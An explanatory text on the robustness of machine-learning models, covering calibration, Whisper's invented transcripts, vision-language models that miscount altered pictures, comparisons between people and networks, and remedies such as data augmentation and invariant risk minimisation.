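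Confidence can even grow as inputs move away from the training data. Far from the data, each score in a ReLU network eventually follows a straight line, so the gap between the two highest scores usually keeps widening. If "cow" leads "camel" by 0.5t at distance t, and the other scores are negligible, the confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.5t))

The confidence is 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. In 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that almost any input to a ReLU classifier, if scaled up far enough, gets a confidence arbitrarily close to 100%, provided no two categories' scores change in exactly the same way as the input changes. Photographs can't be scaled that far, and the theorem doesn't predict how confident a network will be about a bicycle, but it does mean that we can't count on confidence to fall as inputs get further from the training data.

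### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Calibration depends on the pictures as well as on the classifier. The earlier classifier told cows from camels by the animal's outline (80% reliable) and the background (95% reliable). It is perfectly calibrated on its training distribution, where its confidence and accuracy are both 98.7% when the two cues agree and both 82.6% when they conflict. If the backgrounds become random, its average confidence falls only from 95% to 91%, while its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. If the backgrounds are reversed, its average confidence is still 86%, but its accuracy is 5%. Its confidence stays high because it is still based on how reliable the background was in training.

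In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on increasingly corrupted pictures, among other data, and found that every method's calibration got worse as the corruption grew. The usual correction, which rescales the confidence using held-out familiar examples, worked well on familiar pictures but much less well on corrupted ones. Averaging the probabilities of several separately trained networks worked best on the corrupted pictures.

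A badly calibrated classifier may still be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) measured this with the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a version of ViT, the AUC was 0.878 on ordinary ImageNet pictures and averaged 0.854 on 77 shifted sets, nearly all artificially corrupted. So confidence still helped identify the answers more likely to be wrong, whether or not answers given with 90% confidence were still right 90% of the time.

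### How a recogniser invents a sentence

In Whisper and many other recognisers, a part called the decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, using the audio and the text so far:

P(w_1, …, w_T | audio) = Π_t P(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1), audio)

In a made-up example, the transcript so far reads "thank you for" and the speaker then says "washing". In the training transcripts, "watching" is 200 times as likely as "washing" after those words. Clear audio might favour "washing" by 10,000 to 1, making it 50 times as likely overall. If noise cuts the audio's ratio to 2 to 1, "watching" becomes 100 times as likely. Lowering the loss pushes a real decoder towards a similar compromise, although it doesn't keep the two kinds of evidence in separate numbers. The chosen word then becomes part of the context for the next one, so a wrong word makes words that fit it more likely to follow. According to *Calm-Whisper*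 (2025), this word-by-word process amplifies Whisper's hallucinations.

When a recording contains no speech, the audio favours no particular word, so the language patterns the system has learned determine what it writes. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper such recordings and collected the phrases it most often invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), which summarises their results, reports that Whisper's large-v3 version wrote something for 40.3% of the recordings. It often produced subtitle phrases, repeated acknowledgements or applause markers, which look like leftovers from the web captions in its training data. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering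 and Sparse AutoEncoders*, report a rate of 86.9% for the same version on another collection, so the rate depends heavily on the recordings.

### Careless Whisper

Invented text also turns up in ordinary interviews. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, sent 13,140 recordings, about a sentence each, to OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. The speakers were 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed each recording twice because invented text tends to change between runs. When one speaker talked about bread and peanut butter, Whisper added a mixing bowl of softened butter to the first transcript and an egg wash to the second.

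By checking suspicious cases by hand, the researchers confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, since their method missed any invention that came out the same both times. They classed some of the invented text as harmful in 38% of the 312 transcripts that contained it. In 19%, the invented text included violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. In 13%, it included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and in 8%, false claims of authority, such as text imitating a video presenter or directing readers to a website. In one transcript, the system added a blood-soaked stroller to a story about firefighters rescuing a father and a cat. The rest of the text in such transcripts was often very accurate, which makes the additions harder to spot.

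Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from speakers without it. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that long pauses explain the difference, since pauses and faint sounds made up 41% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 15% of the rest. That fits the mechanism, but the evidence is fairly weak. Pauses and faint sounds made up only slightly more of the recordings with invented text than of those without: 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the others. Their regression implies that the longer pauses of speakers with aphasia raise the odds of invented text by about 28%, but that their shorter utterances lower the odds by about 20%. By these figures, the two effects nearly cancel, so pauses explain little of the difference between the groups.

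When the researchers ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again in December 2023, it invented text for only 12. Chance can explain little of this improvement, because 312 of the 374 earlier transcripts of these recordings had contained invented text. The researchers credit an update to Whisper. They also found no comparable inventions when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, and another system might have failed on different ones.

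Later tests found the problem in other companies' systems. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested four recognisers on noise that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and a version of Qwen2-Audio did so for 35.5%. WildASR's hallucination rates also cover several companies' recognisers.

### Does invention increase with the shift?

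*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 recognisers on up to 1,000 recordings from each of more than a dozen collections. GPT-4o mini, a language model, compared each transcript with the correct one and judged whether it contained a hallucination. The paper measured the shift by comparing a network's average internal activity on each collection with its average activity on LibriSpeech. The table gives some of the results for Whisper large-v3 and for HuBERT, which outputs letters frame by frame and has no decoder that continues its own text. WER is in percent, and "invented" is the percentage of recordings with a hallucination.

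| Recordings | Whisper WER | Whisper invented | HuBERT WER | HuBERT invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Conversational speech | 15.5 | 7.9 | 21.3 | 2.4 |
| Medical consultations | 19.2 | 4.5 | 32.2 | 12.0 |
| US Supreme Court | 18.8 | 15.4 | 30.2 | 20.4 |
| Meetings | 23.4 | 10.1 | 44.4 | 29.5 |
| Deliberate noise | 33.3 | 49.8 | 109.8 | 100.0 |

The hallucination rate rose with the size of the shift, with a correlation of 0.91. Word error rate (WER) tracked the shift almost as closely, so much of the rise in hallucinations may reflect errors of every kind becoming more common. Even so, WER is a poor measure of how often a system hallucinates. Whisper made about as many word errors on the medical consultations as on the Supreme Court recordings, but GPT-4o mini found more than three times as many hallucinations in the court transcripts.

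Atwany and colleagues also conclude that recognisers like HuBERT hallucinate less relative to their total errors, which would support the account that the decoder fills gaps from language patterns. However, HuBERT's ratio is low partly because its WER is so high, and in meetings it had almost three times as many hallucinations as Whisper. The hallucination labels, which came from GPT-4o mini, are also doubtful. They matched a human judge's on 60% of the examples checked, while two human judges agreed on 71%. GPT-4o mini also marked every HuBERT transcript of speech with deliberate noise as containing a hallucination. HuBERT spells out sounds letter by letter and is unlikely to have written fluent sentences every time, so the label probably covers a lot of garbled text.

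Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, tried to find where in a speech recogniser the processing stops reflecting the sound. They used two recognisers from Nvidia, each of which passes the sound through 17 or 18 blocks of layers before a final stage turns the result into text. One predicts text frame by frame, and the other also has a small component that keeps track of the text so far. The researchers skipped one block at a time by passing its input on unchanged, then counted the transcripts that had diverged from the correct one. In nearly all cases, this meant that the two shared no sequence of four words.

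Skipping a middle block raised the share of diverging transcripts by at most 8.5 percentage points. Skipping the last block raised it by 94 to 99 points in the frame-by-frame recogniser and by 42 to 88 points in the other. The damaged frame-by-frame recogniser mostly produced garbled fragments, and the other got stuck in repetition. A language model judged none of the 354 transcripts from these and related interventions to be fluent invention.

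So a recogniser can lose its connection to the sound without making up a sentence. Sayed and colleagues describe this loss as necessary but not sufficient for hallucination. Hallucination may also require a strong learned language pattern, since the first of these recognisers has no component for continuing its own text and the second has only a small one. The study did not test this, and it covers only two English recognisers of similar design. Skipping the last block also passes numbers to the final stage in a form it was not trained to handle, so garbled output is not very surprising.

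Their check of automatic detection also gives a reason to be cautious about published rates. The same four-word test flagged 301 transcripts from the undamaged recognisers, but only 9 were fluent inventions under a strict definition. Most of the others were ordinary errors in short sentences.

### Five legs, counted as four

Something similar happens in vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, slightly altered pictures of familiar things and asked five models to count the parts. They gave birds a third leg and dogs a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed single pieces from a chessboard. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

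Every model identified the subject and counted its parts correctly in every unaltered picture. Average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05%, falling to 2.5% for mammals with an extra leg and 1.0% for birds. Overall, 75.7% of the answers matched the usual case, such as four legs for a dog.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures doesn't show that the models can count, because anyone who knows that dogs have four legs can answer without looking. If the models were simply bad at counting, we would expect more of their wrong answers to differ from the usual number, such as six legs for a dog. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, although the number of legs or stripes stayed the same. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the picture, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. These results suggest that recognising the subject leads the models to the usual answer.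 The expected answer can also come from the picture itself, because the models made the same kind of mistake with an odd cell in a grid pattern that the researchers had invented.

Unlike a spoken word hidden by noise, the fifth leg is clearly visible, and the researchers discarded any picture in which the change was debatable. Letting the models reason for longer helped only up to a point, and accuracy on a subset of the questions peaked at about 40%.

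*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar pattern for somewhat newer models. The table gives its counting results in percent.

| Model | Unaltered, right | Altered, right | Altered, usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.2 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1 | 19.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.3 | 14.8 | 83.2 |

Other tasks gave different results. GPT-5 was right on 85.1% of altered industrial pictures and 72.6% of unaltered ones, so the models don't ignore every change. All three models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. *CounterCount* (2026), a similar test with 554 pairs of pictures, includes GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5.

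### Can a system detect that it is failing?

The simplest safeguard is abstention, in which the system withholds its answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the cow-and-camel classifier answers only when outline and background agree. On familiar pictures, it answers 77% of the time, and 98.7% of those answers are right. With random backgrounds, it answers half the time and is right in 80% of those cases, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With reversed backgrounds, it answers 23% of the time, still with 98.7% confidence, but only about 17% of those answers are right. Abstention works here as long as the background doesn't usually suggest the wrong animal.

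Out-of-distribution detection instead looks for inputs that don't resemble the training data, for example by measuring how far a picture's internal numbers are from those of the nearest training pictures. But a classifier may still classify an unfamiliar picture correctly. If it handles sketches well, rejecting every sketch throws away good answers. Shin and Kim found that many out-of-distribution detection methods were worse than plain confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. For ViT, a method based on nearest neighbours had an AUC of 0.494, which is no better than guessing, compared with 0.854 for confidence. Using the highest raw score, which keeps the overall level that softmax discards, gave 0.802.

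The CANARY method adds a second signal to confidence. ViT describes each picture with 768 numbers, and confidence reduces them to one, so a picture can change in many ways that hardly affect the confidence. CANARY ignores the 512 directions in which training pictures vary most. It uses the remaining directions to measure how far the picture lies from correctly classified training pictures of the category the network has chosen. A large distance lowers the combined score.

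Across five networks and 77 shifted sets, the combination did at least as well as confidence in 382 of 385 cases and only slightly worse in the other three. The gains were also small. The AUC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence was less informative. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect a picture that looks typical of the wrong category. For example, a cow on sand may look that way to a network that relies on backgrounds.

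### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital with thousands of its own X-rays but no checked diagnoses for them could use a classifier more safely if it could estimate the classifier's accuracy from the X-rays alone. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for estimating accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets that differed from the models' training data. Some methods use a model's confidence on the new inputs, and another uses how often different models give the same answer. The paper scored each method by the rank correlation between its estimates and the models' true accuracy, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order.

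Nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial corruptions, but none did on two collections of camera-trap pictures. Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods cope with artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. This conclusion is slightly too negative about the agreement method, which exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets and reached 0.97 on ObjectNet. However, it failed on both camera-trap collections, and its correlation was negative on tissue slides from different hospitals (−0.64) and on chest X-rays (−0.53), where models that agreed more tended to be less accurate. This could happen if the models share a shortcut, since they would agree on the same wrong answers.

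Some of the worst scores partly reflect the design of the tests. One test set, for a classifier that detects blond hair, contains only blond men, who were rare in training. A perfect classifier would answer "blond" every time, so a method that compares the model's answers with the usual proportions of blond and other hair would give it a bad score. That method's correlation on this test was −0.92. But methods without this flaw also did badly, and they worked much better on other single-category tests that had no misleading cue. Yu and colleagues report that models tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence because they have learned to associate blond hair with women.

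Even a correlation of 1 would only tell the hospital which of several classifiers is best, not how many diagnoses it gets wrong.

Some speech failures should be easier to detect, because a recording either contains speech or doesn't. The recogniser in *Whisper-Aware LLM* learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is, and it wrote text for only 4.5% of the noise files, though its own developers had put that collection together. Aparin and colleagues found that a simple linear rule can detect information about hallucination in the numbers computed by Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the sound before the decoder starts writing. When they adjusted those numbers to steer Whisper away from hallucinating, large-v3's hallucination rate on recordings without speech fell from 86.9% to 27.3%, while errors on real speech rose slightly. The encoder's output therefore contains a usable warning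 sign, but the decoder often writes a sentence anyway.

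## Do people fail on the same inputs?

People mishear speech and misread pictures too, but human and machine scores on the same test aren't always comparable. In 2015, Deep Speech 2, a paper on a speech recogniser of the same name, reported an error rate of 5.3% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, against 5.8% for people, and suggested that there was probably little room for improvement on such speech. By 2021 the best system had reached 1.4%. On other recordings, though, recognisers trained on LibriSpeech still made roughly twice as many errors as a person.

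Radford and colleagues argue in the Whisper paper that the test measured different abilities in people and recognisers. The people had not practised on LibriSpeech, so their score showed how well they coped with unfamiliar recordings, whereas the recognisers had trained on thousands of recordings from the same collection and were tested only on more of the same. Whisper was tested without that training, and its accuracy across a range of collections was close to a person's, although only one listener was tested. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, professional transcribers working without computer assistance beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point.

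Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people have no finite, controlled training distribution, so it isn't clear which inputs lie outside it. Someone who has never heard a LibriSpeech recording, for example, has still spent decades listening to speech, some of it read aloud. Researchers can at least choose inputs that are unfamiliar to both people and models, which is one reason so many of these experiments use strangely distorted pictures.

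### What a fair comparison requires

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues developed a method in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) that later studies adapted. People and networks classified the same kinds of pictures, choosing from the same 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair. ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog that most people couldn't name, so the researchers added up a network's probabilities for all the breeds to get its probability for "dog". People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise. The short display and the noise were meant to limit how much the brain could reprocess the picture, because the networks process it in a single pass.

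The pictures also have to be difficult enough to cause errors but not so difficult that everyone guesses. Xu and colleagues reanalysed a large set of such experiments and found that people did no better than chance in 11 of 65 conditions, so a network's failure on those pictures is not evidence of brittleness. They also argue that any measure of how closely a network resembles people needs a baseline of how closely people resemble one another.

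### The human lead in 2018

Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 human answers to pictures distorted in twelve ways and compared them with the answers of three networks. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on the other distortions, slightly for low contrast and clearly for noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture, while people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories.

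The team then trained networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on it by a wide margin but often failed on the others. For example, a network trained on pictures sprinkled with black and white dots did no better than chance on pictures with an even grey grain, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Even networks trained on eight distortions got only 11% to 14% right on a type of noise left out of their training, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise. People coped with the distortions even though they had presumably never encountered many of these exact ones either.

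By 2021 people had lost most of their lead over networks. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets. People kept their lead on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. Larger training sets made the biggest difference, so the networks may have already seen these distortions in training.

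### Six distortions that should be new to everyone

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions so artificial that they should hardly occur even on the web. One replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour, to form a mosaic. Two others cover much of the object, one with stickers and the other with geometric shapes. The fourth redraws the picture in short coloured strokes along vertical lines, the fifth adds glitches that shift parts of it sideways and displace the colours, and the sixth overlays a checkerboard that makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker. Each distortion has five strengths, and at the strongest level of each, either people or a standard ViT can only guess.

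The researchers tested 58 vision models on more than 130,000 distorted pictures, and 19 students classified 600 pictures each. The students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose one of 16 categories, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. The last column shows the best of the 18 systems whose scores the paper lists individually.

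| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitches | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best systems beat the best person on four distortions, nearly tied on glitches and did worse on mosaics. They beat the average person on all six. Older networks did much worse. A ResNet-50 averaged 19.9% over the six distortions, while the average person scored 47.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%.

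Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" in each row is the best of about six people, and is not the same person in every row. With more people, the narrow lead on vertical lines might disappear, but the 35-point lead on the checkerboard would be much less likely to. The models also had some of the advantage that Radford and colleagues describe. The distortions were new to both the students and the models, but the original pictures came from ImageNet, and most of the models had trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures.

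Some of the models' success may depend on shortcuts. At the strongest setting, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use whatever background is still visible.

To test whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information, the researchers trained one large ViT further on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. (The paper's scores for the individual distortion strengths imply a smaller gain on stickers, from about 45% to 61%.) On the strongest vertical lines, where people had done better than every model, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The pictures therefore did contain enough information, and the model had failed because it hadn't learned to use it. People might not have been able to use that information, though, since the retrained model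 probably relied on patterns that people don't see.

### Do they get the same pictures wrong?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers agree with how often they would agree by chance. Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

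c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and, with c_obs as the agreement actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If a person and a network each get 80 of 100 pictures right, then by chance they would both be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, for a total agreement of 68%. κ then depends on how many pictures they both get wrong.

| Errors in common | Observed agreement | κ |
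|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as the cat with an elephant's skin, the average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. Networks agreed much more with one another. κ was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system. CORnet-S agreed with people no better than ResNet-50 did.

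Unequal accuracy can explain part of such a gap. If a person gets 90% right and a network 50%, κ can't exceed 0.2, even if the network fails on every picture the person gets wrong. Comparisons at similar accuracy are more informative, and LAION-C makes some possible. Li and colleagues report that κ between people and models ranges from 0 to 0.4 (0.15 to 0.45 in another part of the paper). They conclude that models that match or beat people do so by different methods.

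A low κ between equally accurate observers is evidence that they use different methods, because two observers using the same method should tend to fail on the same pictures. The highest κ values between models and people are harder to interpret, because each LAION-C picture had only one human viewer and the experiment therefore can't show how well two people would have agreed. If two people would have reached a κ of only about 0.33, as they did on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, then some models agree with a person about as well as another person would. Even a high κ wouldn't prove that the methods are the same, since different methods can produce the same errors.

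Xu and colleagues could compare people's errors with each other, which LAION-C doesn't allow, because several people saw the same pictures in the 2021 experiments. They ranked the distortions by how much each lowered people's accuracy and left out those that reduced people to guessing. People's errors overlapped more with other people's than with almost any model's, and in some conditions people also agreed much more with each other on which wrong category to choose. Models trained on pictures with text, such as CLIP, came closest to people overall. ViTs were often the most accurate on clear pictures, but their errors were the least like people's under mild distortion. Under severe distortion, convolutional networks resembled people least. The study doesn't include the strongest LAION-C models, so it doesn't show whether their errors are any closer to people's.

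With only 16 broad categories, neither a model nor a person is penalised for confusing two breeds of dog. People would presumably do better with more than 200 milliseconds, and perhaps with more than 2.5 seconds. Artificial distortions make it more likely that both people and models start without practice, but a model that beats people on checkerboards wouldn't necessarily beat them at recognising a chair lying on its side.

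### Can adversarial pictures mislead people?

The small deliberate changes that fool networks seem to have some effect on people as well. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to mislead ten networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more errors on these pictures than on pictures with the same changes added upside down, so the errors were not just due to lower picture quality. The changes were large enough to see on a longer look.

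In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of one picture, each altered towards a different category, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel's brightness had changed by more than two steps out of 255. This slight preference in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than the one on a network, which may confidently change its answer.

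The same year, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a much stronger effect with changes computed on adversarially trained networks. Even when fairly small, these changes often altered which category people saw, while changes of the same size computed on ordinary networks had little effect. This fits the account that adversarial examples exploit fragile patterns. Under that account, adversarial training makes a network rely less on those patterns, so an attacker has to change something that people also use.

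### Listeners and recognisers

de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe English recordings with background noise at signal-to-noise ratios between −2.5 and 10 decibels. The listeners could replay the recordings. The researchers gave the same recordings to seven recognisers, and also tested versions that noise-reduction software had processed. The table gives some of the word error rates in percent, with any rate above 100% counted as 100%. The last column is for one of the five noise-reduction programs.

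| | Clean | Noisy | Noise reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 14.4 | 18.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9 | 29.8 | 18.9 |
| Whisper base | 2.6 | 14.6 | 17.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 1.9 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| Parakeet | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.2 |

Noise raised people's error rate by 9.5 percentage points, wav2vec 2.0's by 25.9 and that of Parakeet, an Nvidia recogniser trained on about 120,000 hours of English, by only 2.0. The listeners also made more errors than these recognisers on clean speech, so noise doesn't account for all of their disadvantage. Noise reduction made wav2vec 2.0 more accurate, but it made people and the newer recognisers, Whisper and Parakeet, less accurate, probably because it leaves artefacts of its own.

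The recognisers also tended to do badly on the same recordings as people. Across individual recordings, the correlation between a recogniser's accuracy and the listeners' was 0.81 to 0.87 for Parakeet and the Whisper models, and 0.73 to 0.74 for wav2vec 2.0 and another older recogniser. Some of this correlation must arise because both people and recognisers do better on clean recordings than on noisy ones. Capping error rates at 100% also hides Whisper's strangest failures. In a larger set of recordings, Whisper sometimes repeated itself until its error rate passed 2,100%, whereas listeners who can't make out a sentence don't usually write far more words than the speaker said. Without the cap, the correlation for the English-only version of Whisper base fell from 0.82 to 0.32.

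The type of noise matters too. Patman and Chodroff (2024) found that Whisper large outperformed British listeners in every condition tested except pub noise. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners on non-native English in noise, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially when the noise was loud. These results for unfamiliar accents are close to those for pictures. Children's speech still lacks such a comparison, because WildASR has only an overall human score.

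People also get used to a voice. Clarke and Garrett (2004) found that native English speakers processed foreign-accented English more slowly at first, but the delay shrank within a minute of listening. A recogniser's weights normally stay fixed in use, so it can benefit from a speaker's earlier sentences only if they are part of its current input.

Some voices take much longer to learn. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) reports a test with a Czech speaker whose speech is severely impaired. Eight strangers had an average character error rate of 118%, so they understood almost nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them, at 42%, did better than a recogniser adapted to this speaker. That assistant was used to listening without seeing the speaker and had a good idea of what the speaker was likely to say,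 so familiarity with the voice explains only part of the advantage.

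## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

An engineer can make a recogniser less brittle by changing the training data, the loss that training minimises, the finished network's weights, or how the network runs in use. Larger and more varied datasets have helped most so far, while adversarial training targets small, deliberate changes to the input and abstention withholds doubtful answers. But new data can be expensive or impossible to get, so researchers have also tried to make better use of the data and networks they already have. Most of these methods help only if somebody knows in advance something about how the inputs will differ from the training data.

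### Altering the training examples

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. For pictures, a program might crop, mirror, recolour or blur them. For speech, it can mix in recorded noise. To reach a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, it multiplies the noise n by a factor a before adding it to the speech s:

x = s + a · n, where a = √( P_s / (P_n · 10^(SNR/10)) )

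P_s and P_n are the average power of the speech and the noise. If they are equal and the target is 5 decibels, a is 0.56. Echo is a sum of delayed, fainter copies of the speech. A program can compute these copies from measurements of a real room.

A network may learn to handle only the distortions in its training data. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested this for several popular augmentation methods in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They built ten new distortions that were as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible, and set their strength so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives some of the error rates in percent.

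| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | New distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Every augmentation method lost part of its advantage on the new distortions. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the picture, lowered the error rate by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new set. AugMix, which overlays several differently edited copies of a picture, kept more than half of its gain. These losses did not arise simply because the new distortions were harder. Of five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation, three did better on the new set than on ImageNet-C, and the other two lost at most 1.1 points.

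Similarity between the augmentation and the distortion explains much of this. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of nine basic edits, 512 in all. They described each alteration t by f(t), the average change it makes to the numbers in a network's last hidden layer, and measured how close an augmentation method comes to a distortion:

distance = min over sampled edits a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) over the distortion's samples c ‖

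The rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks a bit like motion blur, and training on such pictures helped against motion blur even though none of them had been blurred. Training on pictures with altered colours did not help.

The minimum in the formula matters because a few similar examples are often enough to keep error low. When the researchers trained a network on a mixture of two distortions, its error on one of them stayed low until that distortion had almost disappeared from the mixture. Training on a wide range of alterations therefore offers the best chance of covering an unknown distortion, and irrelevant alterations do little harm. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to image corruption.

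Baranger and Maison trained their spoken-command networks on recordings mixed with vehicle noise, explosions and gunshots. The table gives the best network's error rate in percent. In the last column, the networks received HuBERT features instead of a spectrogram.

| Test recordings | Clean training | Noise training | Noise training with HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
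| Noises used in training | 13.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| New recordings of similar noises | 15.0 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| A different noise collection | 12.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Common Voice | 2.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

Training with noise cut the best error rate by almost two thirds on similar noises and by half on the different collection. Averaged over all 40 networks, however, the changes in clean and noisy accuracy added up to about +16 points for the noises used in training but only +1 for the different collection. On Common Voice, which has other speakers and microphones, noise training nearly doubled the best error rate. HuBERT features removed this side effect, but they take far more computation than a spectrogram.

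### Finding the cue that stays reliable

Augmentation is harder to use when inputs come from a new hospital or landscape, because a program can't easily imitate that change. Researchers can instead collect data in several settings and look for cues that work equally well in all of them.

Suppose half the pictures of cows and camels come from country A and half from country B. The outline agrees with the label in 80% of the pictures from each country. The background agrees in 95% of the pictures from country A and 70% of those from country B. If we pool the pictures, the background agrees 82.5% of the time, so its weight in the best rule is ln(0.825 / 0.175) = 1.55, while the outline's weight is 1.39. The rule therefore still follows the background whenever the two conflict. In the last column below, the background agrees with the label only 5% of the time.

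| Rule | Country A | Country B | Average of A and B | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 5% |
| Outline only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Pooling throws away the one fact that could have exposed the background, which is that its reliability changed from one country to the other.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation to use that fact. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), they split the network into a part Φ, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into an answer. Training minimises the total loss over the settings, but Φ may keep only information for which the same w is best everywhere:

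min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise R_e(w ∘ Φ) in each setting e

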